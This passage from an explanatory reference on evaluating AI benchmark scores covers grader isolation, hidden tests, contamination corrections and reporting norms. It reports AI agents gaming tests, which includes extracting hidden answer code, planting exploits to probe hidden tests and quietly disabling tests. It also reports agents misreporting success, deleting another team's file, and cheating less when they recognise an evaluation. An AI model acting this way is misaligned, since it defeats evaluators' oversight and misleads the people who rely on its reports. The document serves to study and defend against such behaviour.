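2. The program runs there with the test inputs but without the expected outputs.
3. A second program, which the submitted code cannot reach, compares the outputs with the answers.

The separation in the third step matters because code running inside the grading program may be able to read the answers from memory or change how the comparison works. If the test measures speed, each trial also needs a new input. One AutoLab task timed a sorting program five times on the same list, so the program could have saved the sorted list from the first trial and returned it in the other four.

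### When hidden tests demand what the task never stated

The main objection to hidden tests is that they can fail a correct program. If the task says only "return the median", a hidden test might expect an error for an empty list, while a reasonable programmer might return nothing. A visible test would have shown which behavior was expected. SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value partly because of such unstated requirements. They may also partly explain why hiding the tests lowered honest scores in *ImpossibleBench*, although the agents also lost feedback that would have helped them fix real mistakes.

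As a safeguard, Zhao and colleagues gave every task a reference solution that passes all the tests. This proves that passing is possible, but the reference may contain the same unstated choices as the tests. A stronger check is to have someone write a solution from the description alone and investigate every test it fails. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the agents a working program to imitate, so the agents could look up the answer to any question about the required behaviour.

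It also helps to write the tests from the requirements rather than from a finished solution. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, a separate agent turns the requirements into test cases before any game exists. The tests later run on a copy of the finished game and must not change its rules. The agent that writes the tests can still misread the requirements, but it has no solution whose details it could copy into the tests.

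### How often current models game checks

Cheating rates differ widely between models. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. For each of 20 models, the test reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios are private and cover ordinary agent work as well as coding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

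| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore depend on which scenarios Gray Swan included, but the choice of scenarios can't explain the difference between 4% and 50%.

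A low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to real use, because a model may behave better when it recognises the test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this in an environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

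This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line might have worked as a warning as well as information. But peralice saw a similar contrast elsewhere. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments designed to tempt it, yet on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it moved work outside the part of the program that the grader measured.

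Anthropic's tests suggest that its models often recognise when they are being evaluated. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found signs that this affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but says little about how much the behaviour changes or in which direction. A verifier can measure both by running the same tasks with and without a statement that they are a test, and by making the version without it look as much like ordinary work as possible.

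Records of real use avoid the problem but are harder to get. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, another LessWrong post, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. The 2% figure isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because it counts only severe cases and includes sessions where the agent may have had no opportunity or reason to cheat.

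## Judging a published score

Most people who rely on a score did not run the test and may have only a percentage from a launch announcement and a few footnotes. The questions below start with problems that no calculation can correct, so a reader who finds one can stop there.

| Question | What to assume if the publisher gives no answer | Can a calculation correct the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tested system the one on offer? | A special version earned the score | No |
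| Who chose the questions? | The developer chose ones its system could solve | No |
| Who ran the test, and who could block publication? | The developer, so bad results may be missing | No |
| Could the questions have been in the training data? | Yes, if they were public before training ended | Yes, given a limit on the share memorised |
| Could the system reach the answers during the test? | Yes, and nobody reviewed the runs | Only after a review or a rerun |
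| How many versions did the developer try? | Many, and it reported the best | Roughly, given the number |
| Has anyone checked the answer key? | No, and it contains errors | Yes, given the result for each question |
| How many questions were there? | Too few to separate close competitors | Yes |

A missing answer widens the range of abilities that would fit the score, though it isn't evidence of cheating. Sometimes the range is so wide that the score is worthless. For example, a perfect score fits almost any ability if the developer picked the questions because its system had solved them.

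When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it left most of these questions unanswered for one of the scores it published. According to Ganhotra, the company reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and didn't say what the benchmark contained or who had vetted it. The 73.1% therefore means very little by itself. The improvement is slightly more informative, because if both models had memorised the same share of the tasks, the better one would still score higher. But OpenAI may have tuned the newer model on this benchmark, and the difference may be luck. With 100 tasks, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, more than the 4.6-point gain.

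### Correcting for memorised questions

Suppose a developer reports that its system scored 80% on a public benchmark, and contamination tests suggest that the system had memorised between 10% and 30% of the questions. Assume it answered every memorised question correctly. On a test of 100 questions with 10 memorised, it got 70 of the other 90 right, or 78%. With 30 memorised, it got 50 of the other 70 right, or 71%. Its accuracy on unseen questions would therefore be between 71% and 78%. This calculation uses the score formula from the start of this reference, solved for ability.

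The range is too low if the system doesn't always benefit from what it has memorised. If it got only 24 of the 30 memorised questions right, it got 56 of the other 70 right, which is 80%, so the published score needs no correction. The range is too high if the contamination tests missed some copies of the questions, as they often do when the copies are reworded. If the system had memorised half the questions and got all of those right, its score on the rest would be 60%.

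The 71% describes only the 70 unseen questions, which may be harder or easier than the 30 memorised ones. If the system could have solved all 30 without having seen them, its ability on the whole test is 80%, as reported, but it drops to 50% if the system would have failed them all. The range of possible scores for the whole benchmark is therefore much wider, unless someone can show that the memorised questions were typical.

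Sampling error widens the range further, from 71–78% to about 67–82% with 95% margins on a 500-question test. If the developer trained the system on many similar questions, even a correct score for unseen ones would overstate how well it does at other kinds of task.

When nobody has a good estimate of the memorised share, a buyer can work backwards from the ability it needs. If s is the reported score and a is the lowest acceptable ability, the score is good enough as long as the memorised share is below

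c = (s − a) / (1 − a)

If the reported score is 80% and the required score is 70%, this is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The buyer then only has to judge whether the system could plausibly have memorised a third of the test, which is often easier than estimating the exact share but relies on the same assumptions.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a result that depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating (METR, 2026). It was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than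 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR estimates the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

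| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much because the cheating affected the longest tasks, which matter most for a capable model. If cheating counts as success, the model's success rate stays above 50% at every task length METR had, so the estimate depends on extending the trend far beyond the longest task. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks, so almost any large estimate would fit the remaining data.

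METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest probably underestimates what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, but it could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. The highest gives full credit for stolen answers, which won't exist when someone gives the model a new problem. METR was right to publish both. Readers who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate would have thought it looked ordinary and not known how much it depended on a scoring rule. The 270-hour estimate alone would have made them think the model could do several weeks' work.

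METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review was only meant to protect confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

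### Cursor's footnote on Grok 4.5

In July 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, whose tasks come from real sessions in its code editor, according to Epoch AI. A footnote to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor couldn't tell how large the advantage was. It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the code from the training data for future models and began a larger update to the benchmark.

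Withdrawing the score and giving the reason was better than publishing it with a warning. A warning would have been useful if Cursor had known how many tasks the leak affected. If the figure were 10%, for example, the leak could have raised the score by at most 10 points, and readers could have allowed for that. Without such a limit, they couldn't have corrected the score, and most would have used it to compare Grok 4.5 with its rivals anyway. Cursor also had reason to be cautious because it sells the model and owns the benchmark. Dropping the score without an explanation would have been worse, because nobody outside the company would have learned of the leak. Publishing separate scores for tasks that do and don't involve Cursor's code would have been better than withdrawing the score, if the company could have told those tasks apart.

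The withdrawal was incomplete, because a caption on Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, still lists CursorBench among the model's results. Cursor has since moved to a new version of the benchmark, CursorBench 4.1, and reports that Grok 4.7 scores 48.6% on it. That score can't be reliably compared with scores on version 3.1, which Cursor was using in May 2026, because the tasks in the new version may be easier or harder.

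### Audit trails and reporting guidance

Readers could answer several of the questions in the table from the audit trail that Ganhotra proposes. The essay, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, states the norm as "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit results, leak checks and second score mentioned earlier, as well as a statement of how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check at all.

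Readers can't correct a score using only a general warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Readers still don't know which tasks the model had memorised or how many. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its benchmark audits without saying which tasks it had judged to be broken. With a list of those tasks and a model's result on every task in the benchmark, anyone could have recalculated the model's score on the sound tasks alone.

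NIST covers much of the same ground in its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, released in January 2026. The practices are voluntary and, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, are mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors, claim no more than the benchmark was designed to show, and treat internet access as an especially consequential decision.

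The draft also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each question as well as the total, and describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports both ideas and also recommends repeated runs. An agent with a 70% success rate may fail the same 30% of tasks every time, or different ones on each run. A buyer can plan around the first kind of failure but not the second, and a single run doesn't show which kind it is.

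In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) says evaluators should at least disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts matters particularly when the developer paid for the test. ISED also recommends keeping part of the dataset private, although evaluators still disagree about how much. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. Evaluators who can't release any transcripts can still describe how they configured the test and looked for cheating.

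### What small evaluators can afford

These demands could favour large companies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for third-party evaluators, acknowledges that they often have limited resources, but leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice. Even AISI, a government institute, finds that checking for cheating delays its results, and it worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little time to check properly.

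But much of the information in the table at the start of this section takes little work to publish. An evaluator already knows which version it tested, how many questions it asked, whether the system had internet access and who paid. Auditing the tasks and reading the transcripts take more work, but an evaluator can do either on a sample. Suppose an agent scores 80%, and a reviewer reads 50 of its successful runs, chosen at random, and finds no lookup. With 95% confidence, lookup then accounts for less than about 6% of the successes, or 5% of all the tasks. Leaving out that many tasks would lower the score only to about 79%. Fifty transcripts are therefore enough to rule out a large effect, provided the reviewer can recognise lookup.

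AI tools can reduce the work of auditing the tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use agents to inspect individual tasks for problems such as dependencies that the instructions don't mention. People still need to check a sample of the agents' findings. ISED would also let the amount of disclosure depend on the stakes, so a comparison of summarising tools would need less disclosure than a test that decides whether a model is safe to release.

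A rule against publishing any flawed score would do more harm than good. Small evaluators would publish less, leaving buyers more dependent on developers' own figures, and METR could not have published its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule would also penalize evaluators that look for flaws and report them, because those that never looked could still publish.

The best argument for withholding flawed scores is that people repeat a number without its caveats. Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, without learning of the benchmark's problems. Publishers can reduce this risk by including the uncertainty in the headline figure, for example by reporting "71% to 78% on unseen questions" instead of "80%". If they can't put any limit on the error, they should still disclose the result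 but keep it out of rankings.
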